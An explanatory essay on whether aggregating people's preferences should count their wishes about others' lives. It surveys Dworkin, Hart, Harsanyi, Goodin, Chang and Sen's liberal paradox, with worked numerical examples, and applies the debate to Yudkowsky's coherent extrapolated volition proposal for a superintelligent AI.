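# Preferences about other people's lives, and whether an AI that aggregates values should count them

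## Kinds of preference about others, and the AI proposal that had to handle them

People have wishes about other people's lives as well as their own. In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the term *external preferences* for wishes about what other people do or get, such as a parent's wish that a child thrive or a victim's wish that an attacker suffer. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a society that tries to satisfy its members' wishes should count external preferences. The same question arises for the idea, which dates from 2004, that a very powerful AI should act on the combined wishes of humanity.

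### Sorting one person's wishes

Suppose Ruth, who lives in a small town, wants a shorter commute and a knee operation. She wants her daughter to finish university. She wants the man who robbed her mother to go to prison and be miserable there. She would quietly enjoy it if the colleague who got the promotion she wanted did the job badly. She would like her neighbour to stop reading a novel she thinks is obscene. She wants farmers to treat their hens better. She also thinks families who moved to the town last year should have less say over its schools than families who have lived there for generations.

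The preferences about the commute and the knee are personal. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* entry defines a personal preference as one about what I do or get, and an external preference as one about what other people do or get. Dworkin's wording was a little narrower in his essay on the DeFunis case in The New York Review of Books (February 1976), where he wrote of the assignment of goods and opportunities to others. But he also counted a majority's wish that the state repress homosexuality as an external preference. That wish is about conduct, so the dictionary's broader definition fits his examples better.

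Ruth's external preferences differ in their object (what the wish is about) and in their motive.

| Ruth's wish | Object | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Her daughter finishes university | Another's welfare | Love |
| The robber is miserable in prison | Another's welfare | Retribution |
| Her colleague fails | Another's welfare | Spite |
| Her neighbour stops reading the novel | Another's conduct | Moral disapproval |
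| Farmers treat hens better | Farmers' conduct and hens' welfare | Concern for those who cannot speak for themselves |
| Newcomers have less say over schools | The weight that others' wishes receive | A belief about who belongs |

The object of a preference and the motive behind it vary independently. A man's wife and his disapproving neighbour may both want him to stop drinking, but for different reasons. People can want the same suffering for someone out of retribution or out of spite, but retribution depends on a belief that the person did wrong. Ruth might drop her wish about the robber if she learned that the police had the wrong man. Her envy of her colleague doesn't depend on such a belief. The wish about the novel is a *meddlesome* preference, meaning an external preference about another person's private affairs.

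Dworkin's own list included political, altruistic and moralistic preferences. In his example of a political preference, healthy citizens with nothing to gain want scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than to a Black patient who needs it more. They want one person's need to count for less than another's, which makes their preference similar to Ruth's view of the newcomers. Dworkin did not treat spite or retribution as separate kinds, though both matter a good deal in deciding what an AI should do.

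External preferences include much of what people admire in one another. Dworkin acknowledged this in a July 1976 reply to readers in The New York Review of Books, writing that nobody could be a liberal without holding some external preferences, namely liberal ones. He objected to officials who treat the popularity of such preferences as a reason for a policy.

### A wish that is both

Some preferences are hard to classify. Dworkin compared two men whom law schools had rejected. The University of Texas rejected Sweatt, who was Black, because state law allowed only whites to attend. The University of Washington rejected DeFunis, who was Jewish, in 1970, although his scores and grades would have got him in if he had belonged to one of several minority groups. Dworkin wanted to explain why the Texas policy was unjust even if most Texans preferred it, so he had to ask exactly what those Texans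 preferred.

A white applicant who favours segregation because it reduces competition for places has a personal preference, while one who favours it out of contempt for Black people has an external preference. Both would give a pollster the same answer. The preference of a white student who simply wants white classmates is harder to classify. It seems to concern only the company he keeps, but Dworkin called it "parasitic upon external preferences" because such a student often wants white company out of contempt for Black people as a group.

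One might try to separate the personal element of a preference from the external one by asking what the person would want if the outcome no longer affected them. If Ruth would still want the robber in prison after she and her mother had emigrated, then their safety does not explain her wish. The test fails for the student. He may not care who sits in classrooms he will never enter, yet contempt may still be the whole reason for his choice of company. Dworkin concluded that no practical test can tell the two elements apart in cases like this, and The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy records that critics doubted whether anyone could find a clear line between the two kinds of preference. The difficulty is worst where prejudice is strongest, which is also where a rule against counting external preferences would be most needed.

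### Preference, intensity and aggregation

A preference here is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, and its intensity is how strongly she prefers that outcome. Two people can rank a pair of outcomes in the same order even though one barely cares and the other cares a great deal. An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Majority voting is one such rule, and it ignores intensity.

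Utilitarians have usually wanted a rule that takes intensity into account. Jeremy Bentham proposed to add up the pleasure that a policy brings to everyone and subtract the pain. His critics replied that no single feeling of pleasure is common to everything people enjoy, and that nobody could measure and add such feelings across a population. Later utilitarians proposed to find out what each person prefers and how intensely, and to choose the policy that best satisfies those preferences overall. Many economists deny that the intensity of different people's preferences can be compared, even in principle. Dworkin assumed that rough comparisons are possible, because his objection was a different one.

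One of Dworkin's examples, with invented numbers, shows the fault. A town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre. Sixty residents want the pool and forty want the theatre, so the pool wins a majority vote. Now suppose each theatregoer cares twice as much as each swimmer. If a swimmer's wish counts as 1 and a theatregoer's as 2, the theatre wins by 80 to 60. Then add thirty residents who would use neither building but think the theatre immoral, and count each of their wishes as 1. The pool now wins by 90 to 80, although nobody's own use of either building has changed. He held that counting those thirty wishes fails to treat the theatregoers as equals.

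Let u_i(x) be how strongly person *i* favours option *x*. The utilitarian rule picks the *x* with the largest sum of u_i(x) over everyone. To leave out external preferences, an official would split each u_i(x) into a personal part p_i(x) and an external part e_i(x), and add up only the personal parts. This is easy for the thirty moralists, whose personal part is zero, but not for the student who wants white classmates, because nobody can say how much of his u_i belongs in p_i.

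### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), proposed an AI that acts on everyone's wishes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He asked what a superintelligent machine should do if its builders had already solved the technical problem of giving it a stable goal. He distrusted any list of moral principles that programmers might write into it, including his own, because earlier generations had accepted slavery as normal and he expected later ones to be horrified by something people now take for granted. He also thought that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he hoped that including all of humanity would give people less reason to fight over the machine.

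A person's *volition* is what he is after, which may differ from what he chooses. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A and his volition is box B. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to humanity as a whole. It is what we would wish for if we had more knowledge, "thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together, to the extent that the resulting wishes agree. The condition about being the people we wished we were lets a person's hopes for her own character count against desires she would rather not have. Yudkowsky included growing up together because people change one another's minds, and he did not want to extrapolate anyone in isolation.

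The machine first models each person's mind in as much detail as the task needs, then extrapolates how that mind would change. Yudkowsky described the ideal to approximate as inserting new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what they would believe after fifty years of growing up. Because this yields a range of possible answers, the machine also estimates how unpredictable the answer is ("spread"), how far it contradicts itself ("muddle") and how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is today ("distance"). Next it looks across people for *coherence*, which means strong and clear agreement among many extrapolated wishes that strong disagreement does not cancel, so the strength of wishes counts as well as their number. The machine acts only after these steps, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future.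 Where wishes diverge, it leaves the options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it stops instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting procedure, whose output might be a constitution, a different kind of AI, or an orderly shutdown. Before he released the essay, he had decided that the rules about coherence and influence might not belong in the starting procedure, and he left both versions in the text. Objections to those rules therefore apply to a part of the proposal he was not firmly committed to.

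All of Ruth's wishes go into the model, whether they are about herself, the robber, the neighbour or the hens. A wish may drop out because she would lose it on learning more, because she would not want it included, or because other people strongly oppose it, regardless of whose life it concerns. Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to weaken or cancel a good deal of hatred, but he did not propose a rule excluding wishes about others.

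He had a reason to keep some external preferences. He argued that a six-month-old infant does not yet want to become an adult human being, though its parents want that for it. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's mind might turn the infant into something its parents would grieve over. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, includes only living humans in the extrapolation, so animals such as Ruth's hens are protected only if people want that for them. They would lose that protection if the designers excluded every external preference.

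A reader's comment on the same page explains why abundance would not resolve the issue. In a rich enough future, everyone who wants a happy, normal life could probably have one. But many people also have preferences about the world at large, and these would almost certainly compete for the resources needed to realise them.

### Where the proposal stands

Yudkowsky has not withdrawn CEV, but he does not recommend it for a first attempt. Arbital presents it as the ideal use of a superintelligence for builders who are extremely confident that they can aim it at a complicated target, and advises giving a first system a limited task instead. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's website, he called CEV "unworkable", arguing that what the machine would have to learn is too strange and complicated to teach correctly on the first try. He went further in a 2023 note on Arbital, writing that CEV was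 probably not a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to deliberate.

Coherent extrapolated volition is still used as a reference point. Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, treats it as the long-standing answer to what "human values" means and offers a replacement. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry, last edited in April 2026, writers now often use the term more loosely, for what an idealised version of a single person would want, apart from any plan to build an AI.

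Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, applies CEV to a single person. He argues that much of a dictator's cruelty serves to keep him in power, that dictators have friends and people they love, and that after long reflection most of them would probably want a world of flourishing people. Several commenters disagreed. One replied that plenty of people enjoy having an outgroup to be cruel to, and might endorse that enjoyment however long they reflected. Both sides relied on their sense of human character, and they disagreed almost entirely about external preferences. The single-person version also lacks a safeguard that the 2004 proposal had, because when only one mind is extrapolated, nobody else's opposition can cancel a cruel wish.

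Yudkowsky's 2004 document does not mention Dworkin or the economist Amartya Sen, who proved in 1970 that respect for unanimous preferences can conflict with individual liberty, and it does not use the term "external preference". Applying their work to CEV is therefore a reconstruction, and it fits imperfectly. Dworkin objected to adding up people's actual preferences, whereas CEV changes the preferences first and then looks for agreement among them. His argument applies to CEV only to the extent that wishes about other people remain after the extrapolation and still affect what the machine does.

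## Dworkin's case for leaving external preferences out, and Hart's reply

### How other people's feelings change a person's weight

When people care about one another's lives, adding up their preferences gives some lives more weight than others, even though utilitarians promise that everyone will count for one. We can calculate how much more with simple algebra.

Let w_i stand for how well person *i*'s own life goes, leaving aside her wishes about anyone else. Let c_ij stand for how much she cares about person *j*'s life compared with her own. This number is positive if she loves *j*, negative if she is hostile and zero if she is indifferent. Her utility is her own welfare plus, for every other person *j*, c_ij times w_j:

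U_i = w_i + Σ_j c_ij w_j

Now add up everyone's utility and collect the terms that contain one particular person's welfare. Person *j*'s welfare enters once through her own utility and again, multiplied by c_ij, through the utility of each person who has feelings about her. The total therefore gives her life the weight

1 + Σ_i c_ij

where the sum runs over everybody else. If nobody has feelings about anybody else, every life has a weight of 1.

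Suppose a town has 100 residents, and 99 of them dislike the hundredth, Martin. Each of the 99 gives his welfare a weight of −0.02. The dislike is mild, since none of them would give up one unit of her own welfare unless he lost at least fifty. Yet the combined weight on his welfare is 1 − (99 × 0.02) = −0.98, so the total rises whenever his life gets worse. If the town takes ten units of welfare from him, the others gain 0.2 each, or 19.8 between them, without any improvement in their own lives, and the total rises by 9.8.

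The more hostile people there are, the less each has to dislike Martin for his weight to reach zero. The dislike needed from each is 1 divided by the number of hostile people, which is about 0.01 for 99 people and one millionth for a million. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism against cases like this by doubting that real hatred is ever intense enough to outweigh its victims' suffering. The legal scholar Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replied that the case requires only more Nazis and fewer victims, not fiercer Nazis. He added that discounting external preferences would not solve the problem. If an official counted the townspeople's hostility at a tenth of its strength, it would take 500 people instead of 50 to bring Martin's weight to zero, but a large enough crowd would still do it.

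The formula assumes that people care as much about the tenth unit of Martin's loss as about the first. If a small humiliation would satisfy them, harming him further would soon stop raising the total. But Martin can suffer even if his weight stays positive. If each of the 99 gives his welfare a weight of only −0.005, his total weight is 0.505, and he will get the town's last dose of a medicine only if it would help him about twice as much as it would help anyone else. The racists in Dworkin's medicine example would produce the same result.

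Chang collected cases in which preferences like these might decide a policy. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they dislike merely knowing that a small minority lives among them, and pointed out that a utilitarian sum might favour removing the minority. Amartya Sen compared two ways in which a poor man could gain at a richer man's expense: the government redistributes some of the richer man's wealth, or it allows the poor man to torture him for pleasure. Sen stipulated that each man ends up with the same utility either way, so anyone who judges only by amounts of utility must rank the two outcomes as equally good.

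Chang also asked whether satisfying racist, xenophobic or homophobic preferences should count as a reason for segregation, limits on immigration or discriminatory laws. Counting it might decide marginal cases. He cited the 1984 case *Palmore v. Sidoti*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The court held that the law may not give effect to private prejudice, even though such prejudice may be beyond the law's reach.

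### The charge of double counting

Dworkin wanted officials to leave external preferences out of the sum. He made this case in his February 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books and again in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). In one version of his choice between a swimming pool and a theatre, some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 residents want the theatre for their own use, 30 want to swim, and 20 non-swimmers admire athletes, and that all of them care equally. The theatre wins by 40 to 30 if only personal preferences count, but the pool wins by 50 to 40 if the non-swimmers' external preferences count too.

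Dworkin called this "a form of double counting". The swimmers benefit from their own preferences and also from those of people who are pleased to see them swim. The 30 swimmers have 50 units of support, or one and two-thirds each, while each theatregoer has one.

Dworkin's complaint went beyond the fact that the theatregoers lost. He distinguished a right to equal treatment, meaning an equal share of some good, from a right to treatment as an equal, meaning the same concern and respect as anyone else. If a father has two children, and one is dying of a disease that makes the other uncomfortable, he does not show equal concern by tossing a coin for the last dose of the drug. People who receive equal concern can still end up with less. If 50 residents had wanted to swim, the theatregoers would have had no grievance, because the town would have given their wish full weight and found it outnumbered.

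Dworkin thought utilitarianism owed much of its appeal to its impartiality. It seems to make the success of my preference depend only on how much I want something and how many others want the same thing or something incompatible with it. Once external preferences count, my success also depends on how much other people like me or approve of how I live. People whom others dislike can't easily offset this disadvantage, since they may be unable or unwilling to develop hostile preferences of their own.

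In practice, officials cannot remove external preferences from votes. Dworkin's remedy was to give people rights that rule out in advance the decisions that external preferences would probably determine. Sexual freedom and free speech qualify, because many people want to restrict what others do in bed or say in public. Dworkin did not include the freedom to contract for a working day of more than ten hours, because he could think of no reason to expect that a limit on working hours would give effect to anyone's external preferences. On this account, a liberty becomes a right because a count of preferences is likely to treat it unfairly, whether or not it matters more to a human life than other liberties do.

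### Hart's reply

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, reprinted in Nino's 1992 anthology *Rights*). Hart began with a literal case of double counting. If a Brahmin's vote counts twice and an Untouchable's once, the procedure fails to treat them as equals, and the remedy is to give the Untouchable an equal vote. In the swimming pool case, by contrast, 90 residents have a preference and each preference counts once. Ignoring the 20 who admire athletes would be "undercounting", which Hart thought was presumably as bad as double counting.

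Hart also discussed Parliament's 1967 reform of the law against homosexual acts in England. He thought it quite possible that heterosexual liberals, who wanted the freedom for others and had nothing to gain from it themselves, had decided the outcome. He asked how the losing side could complain that the procedure had failed to treat anyone as an equal, when its own external preferences had counted too.

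The charge of double counting is even harder to support for hostile preferences, since the 99 people who dislike Martin are not adding their support to anyone's wish for himself. Hart thought Dworkin was relying here on a different idea, that people who lose a liberty because others disapprove of them have been treated as inferior. He argued that if this is the objection, the preferences are at fault because they deny liberty and respect, not because they are about other people. He also did not accept that losing such a vote is an insult. The result may mean only "You and your supporters are too few", and the losers can keep trying to persuade the rest. A majority may even restrict a practice it considers sinful because it is concerned for the people who engage in it.

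Hart also thought that rights needed a better foundation than this. If people have a right to sexual freedom only because prejudice would otherwise distort the count, they lose that right as society grows tolerant. The argument also doesn't protect anyone from a tyrant who never appeals to the general welfare. Personal preferences can be just as dangerous to liberty, as when people want to silence a speaker because they fear for their own prosperity or safety. Every c_ij in the formula could be zero and the total could still favour censorship. Hart concluded that some liberties are too precious to depend on a count of preferences, whether personal or external.

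### Sarah and the Nazi

In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin rebuilt the argument. He still thought "double counting" a fair description, but said it was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it", and he did not press it. He disputed Hart's comparison with voting. Someone who gives her only vote to Sarah has none left for herself, so discarding it would cheat her. Preferences in a utilitarian sum are not limited in this way, so a person who reports a wish for Sarah's success on top of all her wishes for herself has more influence over the total than a person who reports only wishes for herself.

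A community's constitution could say outright that Sarah's preferences count twice as much as anyone else's. Dworkin expected everyone to reject that as unequal. He thought a neutral constitution would be no more equal in practice if a surprising number of people loved Sarah and strongly wanted her preferences to count double, and officials tried to satisfy that wish along with all the others. Sarah would then receive far more than she otherwise would. In a community of 100, even slight affection could double her weight, since it would be enough for the other 99 people to each put a weight of about 0.01 on her welfare.

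His other example is a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Dworkin thought a utilitarian could not consistently count this wish. She adds up preferences because she believes nobody is more entitled than anyone else to have his preferences satisfied, so she must regard the Nazi's wish as unjust. She could reply that she doesn't accept his theory and is only recording that he will be disappointed if he does not get his way, as she would record anyone's disappointment. Dworkin's answer was that she can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, a children's game, because neither taste conflicts with her theory of justice. But she cannot have a duty both to defeat the Nazi's theory and to help satisfy his desire to see it put into practice.

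Dworkin derived two rights from this. *Political independence* means that no one may lose goods or opportunities because others think he deserves less for being who he is, or because they care less for him than for other people. *Moral independence* gives the same protection to someone whose way of life others consider degrading.

Dworkin also had to say what officials should do when motives are mixed. People who object to pornographic posters may want to control how others live or to protect their own and their children's experience of sex, and often they want both. Discarding every mixed objection would be unfair to people with a real stake of their own. He therefore allowed restrictions based on mixed motives if they do no serious damage to the people they restrict. This could permit a rule confining pornography shops to certain districts, but not a ban on reading pornography at home.

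On the 1967 reform, Dworkin replied that Hart had misread his argument. He accepted that citizens may campaign and vote for what they believe is just, and objected, as he had in 1976, only to counting a belief's popularity in its favour. As a test, he asked whether reform would have been any less right if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted it. He thought the case for it would have been just as strong, although Parliament would not have acted. An invented example supports him. Suppose five people want the freedom for themselves, 45 liberals want it for them, and 40 others oppose it. Reform wins by 50 to 40 if every preference counts, and by 5 to 0 if external preferences are left out. The second result would be the same even if all the liberals changed their minds.

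### Which version survives

The weighted-sum formula helps to explain why neither man could convince the other. Both described the arithmetic correctly, but they disagreed about what has to be equal. Hart looked at each person's say, which is equal because each U_i enters the sum once. Dworkin looked at the weight the same sum gives to each person's welfare, which is −0.98 for Martin and 2 for Sarah.

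The double-counting argument fails as a complaint about procedure, because nobody's preference is counted twice. Dworkin's point about voting doesn't save it, because an official could give everyone the same total influence, so that any influence a person uses on others reduces what she has for herself. In Martin's town this means dividing each hostile person's utility by 1.02. Each of them then puts about 0.98 on her own welfare and −0.0196 on Martin's, and Martin's weight in the total is still about −0.94. Everyone now has an equal say in Hart's strictest sense, but the total still rises when Martin's welfare falls.

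The argument from Sarah and the Nazi is stronger, but it doesn't prove the contradiction Dworkin wanted to show. Chang pointed out that a utilitarian can believe a political theory is false, try to talk people out of it, and still think she ought to count their wishes while they hold it. The lawyers and economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell treat fairness this way. They reject it as a principle but count it as one of people's tastes. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) raises a similar doubt. If the Nazi's theory won a utilitarian count, its justification would be utilitarian, which would undermine the Nazi's own claim that the theory was true.

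Dworkin allowed an exception for a theory that said only how a community should choose its constitution. Such a theory could count the Nazi's preference without contradicting itself, because it would not yet be a theory of what people are owed. CEV is close to this exception because it is a starting procedure that might produce a constitution, so the charge of contradiction has little force against it. There is still the moral complaint that people whom many others disliked would be at a disadvantage even in the choice of a constitution.

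That complaint is the part of Dworkin's argument that survives. If the reason for adding up preferences is that each person's life matters equally, it makes no sense to let other people's affection or contempt determine how much a life matters. Someone who adds up preferences for a different reason can reject this argument. The economist John Harsanyi gave such a reason in 1953, when he derived utilitarianism from what self-interested people would choose if they did not know which member of society they would turn out to be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 people in Martin's town has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 0.2 from his loss of ten units, and a 1 per cent chance of being Martin. On average she gains about 0.1, so she would accept the arrangement. Chang noted that utilitarianism does abandon its founding idea by excluding external preferences if that idea is Harsanyi's,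 but not if it is equal concern.

Hart's remark about content suggests a narrower rule, which would exclude only preferences that deny other people's equal worth. C. Edwin Baker, another legal scholar in Chang's survey, proposed something close to it. The rule would exclude the Nazi's wish and keep the liberals' wishes of 1967. But it would still count many hostile beliefs against the people whose lives they condemn. As Larry Alexander observed, someone can believe that heterosexuality is the only proper form of sexuality, or that it is immoral for women to do certain jobs, without believing that anyone has less worth as a person.

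### Harsanyi's exclusions and Goodin's laundering

Harsanyi also excluded some external preferences, but for a different reason from Dworkin's. In a later essay that Chang quotes, he proposed leaving out "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that a utilitarian's obligations to other people come from general goodwill towards them. However much goodwill I feel for one person, it can't oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful man remains a member of the moral community, but the part of his personality that wants to hurt people has no claim to be counted.

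Harsanyi's argument avoids a weakness in Dworkin's. Chang observed that many external preferences involve no claim about what is true. A sadist need not have a theory about who deserves to suffer, and a person who loves Sarah may simply love her. It is hard to see how such feelings could contradict utilitarianism in the way a rival political theory might. Harsanyi's argument does not depend on such a contradiction, because he asked whether goodwill could give anyone a reason to help satisfy these preferences.

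Harsanyi also wanted to correct people's preferences before counting them. He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind that favoured rational choice. He did not rely on this correction alone to deal with malice, and added a separate rule excluding malicious preferences. Yudkowsky later proposed a similar correction, which he called extrapolation, but did not include such a rule.

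At this stage Harsanyi recognised that most people give more weight to their families and friends than to strangers, and he still included these attachments among the personal preferences that make up social utility. But favouritism can disadvantage outsiders much as hatred does. Suppose that everyone in a town of 100 gives their own welfare a weight of 1. Ninety of them also give a weight of 0.01 to the welfare of every other member of their own group and nothing to the remaining ten, who have no feelings about anyone else. Although nobody is hostile to anyone, each member of the majority has a total weight of 1.89 and each member of the minority has a weight of 1, so a doctor who followed the total would treat a majority patient first unless the minority patient stood to gain nearly twice as much. Chang had the same worry about a white man who takes pleasure in the success of Black people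 but more pleasure in the success of other whites. By 1988 Harsanyi had accepted Dworkin's conclusion that utilitarians should leave out all external preferences, including kind ones.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin named this approach in a 1986 essay, "Laundering Preferences", which Chang also draws on. To launder preferences is to filter them before adding them up, by refusing to count certain classes of desire. A right of Dworkin's kind instead rules out certain decisions after people have voted. An obvious objection to any filter is that whoever designs it is imposing her own values while claiming to respect everyone's wishes. Goodin replied that some filters follow from the decision to aggregate preferences at all, because the reason for aggregating them has implications for which ones ought to count.

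Goodin's reply shows how someone could justify filtering preferences, but it does not settle which ones to exclude. If people aggregate preferences because each life matters equally, they must exclude wishes that some lives should matter less. If they aggregate them because each person is entitled to a say in what her society becomes, it is hard to justify excluding any preferences, even those of the people who dislike Martin.

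### A parent's love and a wish for justice

Two wishes that most people would want counted make a fair test of these rules. One is a parent's wish that her child do well. The other is a disinterested wish for justice, such as a comfortable citizen's wish for a welfare programme that will never benefit him. The table applies three rules to these wishes and to Martin's case. It assumes that the town dislikes Martin out of malice, and that the child has two parents who each care as much about her welfare as about their own.

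| Rule | Martin's weight | The child's weight | The wish for justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every preference | −0.98 | 3 | Counts |
| Leave out malice and envy, as Harsanyi first proposed | 1 | 3 | Does not count |
| Leave out all external preferences, as Dworkin and later Harsanyi proposed | 1 | 1 | Does not count |

The child's weight of 3 does not clearly favour the rules that produce it. An orphan has a weight of 1, so an official who followed the total would spend money on the orphan rather than the child with parents only if it did the orphan more than three times as much good. Ignoring parental love seems to be an advantage here. Leaving out external preferences would still count the child's own wishes, if she can form them, and her parents' wish to take part in her life, since that is about what they do themselves. This does not help Yudkowsky's infant, who has few wishes of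 her own.

Ignoring people's love for each other does more damage when they act on it. Suppose Ruth gives up something worth 5 to her so that her daughter can have something worth 4, and she cares one and a half times as much about her daughter's welfare as about her own. Ruth prefers to make the gift, since 1.5 × 4 is more than 5, and her daughter prefers it too. But an official who counts only personal preferences would weigh a loss of 5 against a gain of 4 and conclude that the gift made things worse. Counting only personal preferences therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle, which requires a combined ranking to place one option above another whenever everyone prefers it.

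Chang saw the same problem in Dworkin's treatment of an ascetic who consumes little so that others can have more. Dworkin classed this preference as parasitic on external ones and would not count it, which implies that a planner has some reason to make the ascetic consume more, or to discourage environmentalists from recycling. Chang did not think Dworkin meant to endorse such policies. He quoted the economist Michael Hanemann, who remarked that no economist had ever excluded Catholics from estimates of the demand for fish on the grounds that they ate it out of duty. Chang's own rule was to count people's moral convictions when they shape how those people live their own lives, and to ignore convictions about how others should live. This rule resolves the cases of the ascetic and the environmentalist, but Ruth's is harder because her sacrifice concerns her own life and she makes it entirely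 for the sake of her daughter's.

Harsanyi's first rule excludes the disinterested wish for justice, as Dworkin's does. Harsanyi treated love as a personal preference, but he put people's moral preferences in a separate category and did not use them to calculate social utility. Ruth's wish that the robber be miserable in prison is therefore excluded whether it comes from resentment, which is on Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences, or from a belief about what robbers deserve, which would make it a moral preference.

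Dworkin argued that officials can ignore people's preferences for justice without making policy less just. A reader of his 1976 essay objected that every welfare programme depends on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books in July 1976 that a programme can be justified by the personal preferences of everyone it affects, or by a direct argument that it is fair. He called the second kind of justification an *ideal* argument. It appeals to the soundness of a moral principle, so a good programme would be just as good in a society whose majority opposed it.

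Dworkin could leave out everyone's wish for justice because the officials in his theory had another way to reach it. A legislator or judge can consider whether a principle is sound and then act on the answer. CEV has no equivalent step, because it acts only on people's extrapolated wishes. If its designers removed people's disinterested convictions and changed nothing else, justice would count only where someone wanted it for herself.

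## Sen's proof that liberty and unanimity can conflict

Leaving out external preferences can override a wish that everyone involved shares, as it did with Ruth's gift to her daughter. But counting them can conflict with individual liberty. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that a society which always follows unanimous preferences cannot also guarantee two of its members the final say over one private matter each. His example needs only one book and two people who each care a good deal about what the other reads.

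### The three conditions

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, studied rules that turn everyone's ranking of some options into one combined ranking. He asked only that the combined ranking contain a best option, meaning one that no other option beats. This excludes loops, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Write x P_i y for "person *i* prefers x to y", and x P y for "the combined ranking puts x above y". Sen's conditions are:

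- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an answer for every logically possible combination of individual rankings.
- *The Pareto principle*: if x P_i y for every person *i*, then x P y.
- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options. If *i* is decisive over x and y, then x P_i y implies x P y, and y P_i x implies y P x.

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all three.

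The conditions are weak. This version of the Pareto principle applies only when everyone prefers one option to another, so it doesn't apply if even one person is indifferent. Minimal liberalism requires protection for only two people and may leave everyone else unprotected. Sen's examples of a suitable pair of options were whether a person's walls are pink or white, and whether the person sleeps on their back or belly, with everything else in society unchanged.

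The formal condition is not limited to private matters, however. Craven (1982), in *Liberalism and Individual Preferences*, pointed out that it would also cover a right to decide whether my neighbour is executed without trial, which nobody would call a liberal right. The theorem is therefore about liberty only if someone first judges which matters belong to whom.

### Prude, Lewd and one copy of the book

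Sen's two characters, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel whose British publisher had stood trial for obscenity in 1960. There are three options:

- a: Prude reads it.
- b: Lewd reads it.
- c: nobody reads it.

Prude would like nobody to read the book (c), but he would rather read it himself (a) than let Lewd read it (b). He ranks the options c, a, b. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would be even happier if Prude had to read it. He ranks them a, b, c.

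Options b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads. That is Lewd's own affair and he prefers to read, so b P c. Options c and a differ only in whether Prude reads. That is Prude's own affair and he prefers not to, so c P a. Neither man has the final say between a and b, but both prefer a, so the Pareto principle gives a P b. The combined ranking is a cycle (a P b, b P c, c P a), so whichever option society picks, another is ranked above it.

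Adding more people does not break the loop if they also prefer a to b. It might seem that a second copy would. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes that Sen's two choices are not independent, because at most one of the men can read the book. So give each man a copy, which makes four options, and suppose they rank them like this:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
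| Prude | Neither reads | Only Prude reads | Only Lewd reads | Both read |
| Lewd | Both read | Only Prude reads | Only Lewd reads | Neither reads |

Prude prefers not to read the book whatever Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read it whatever Prude does. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads it, yet both would rather that only Prude did. The loop is back, this time as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each choose what suits them end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached.

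Sen blamed the Pareto principle for the conflict. Chang quotes his later conclusion that the principle is unacceptable "as a universal rule", and his admission that there is something very central in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members want. Kaplow and Shavell drew the opposite lesson from a similar argument. They count fairness only as one of people's tastes, and they held that any principle of fairness given independent weight will sometimes make everyone worse off, which they saw as a reason to give up the fairness principle.

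### Adding intensities

Sen's rule uses only rankings, so information about how strongly each man holds his preferences might help resolve the conflict. Suppose each man's utility runs from 0 for his worst option to 1 for his best. Let t be Prude's utility from his middle option, a, and s be Lewd's utility from his middle option, b. The last column counts only personal preferences, which are Prude's preference not to read the book himself and Lewd's preference to read it himself.

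| Option | Prude | Lewd | Sum | Sum of personal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: Prude reads | t | 1 | 1 + t | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| b: Lewd reads | 0 | s | s | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| c: nobody reads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Since t is more than 0 and s is less than 1, a has the highest sum whatever the exact intensities are, and Prude has to read a book he would rather not read.

On a scale where Prude loses more from a than Lewd gains, c has the highest total. But b can't have the highest total on any scale, because both men get more from a. A utilitarian who counts every preference can therefore never choose b, the outcome in which each man decides about his own reading.

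With external preferences removed, b wins, and it is the outcome each man favours when only his own reading counts. Dworkin's rule thus gives the liberal result here, although neither man prefers b to a.

### Blau's definition of meddling

In 1975 the economist Julian Blau asked what kind of people face this conflict. He wanted to say that they care more about each other's affairs than about their own, without assuming that how much they care can be measured. He did this by looking at which preferences enclose others. If someone ranks w above x, x above y and y above z, then his preference for w over z must be stronger than his preference for x over y, because the step from w to z includes the step from x to y as well as those from w to x and from y to z.

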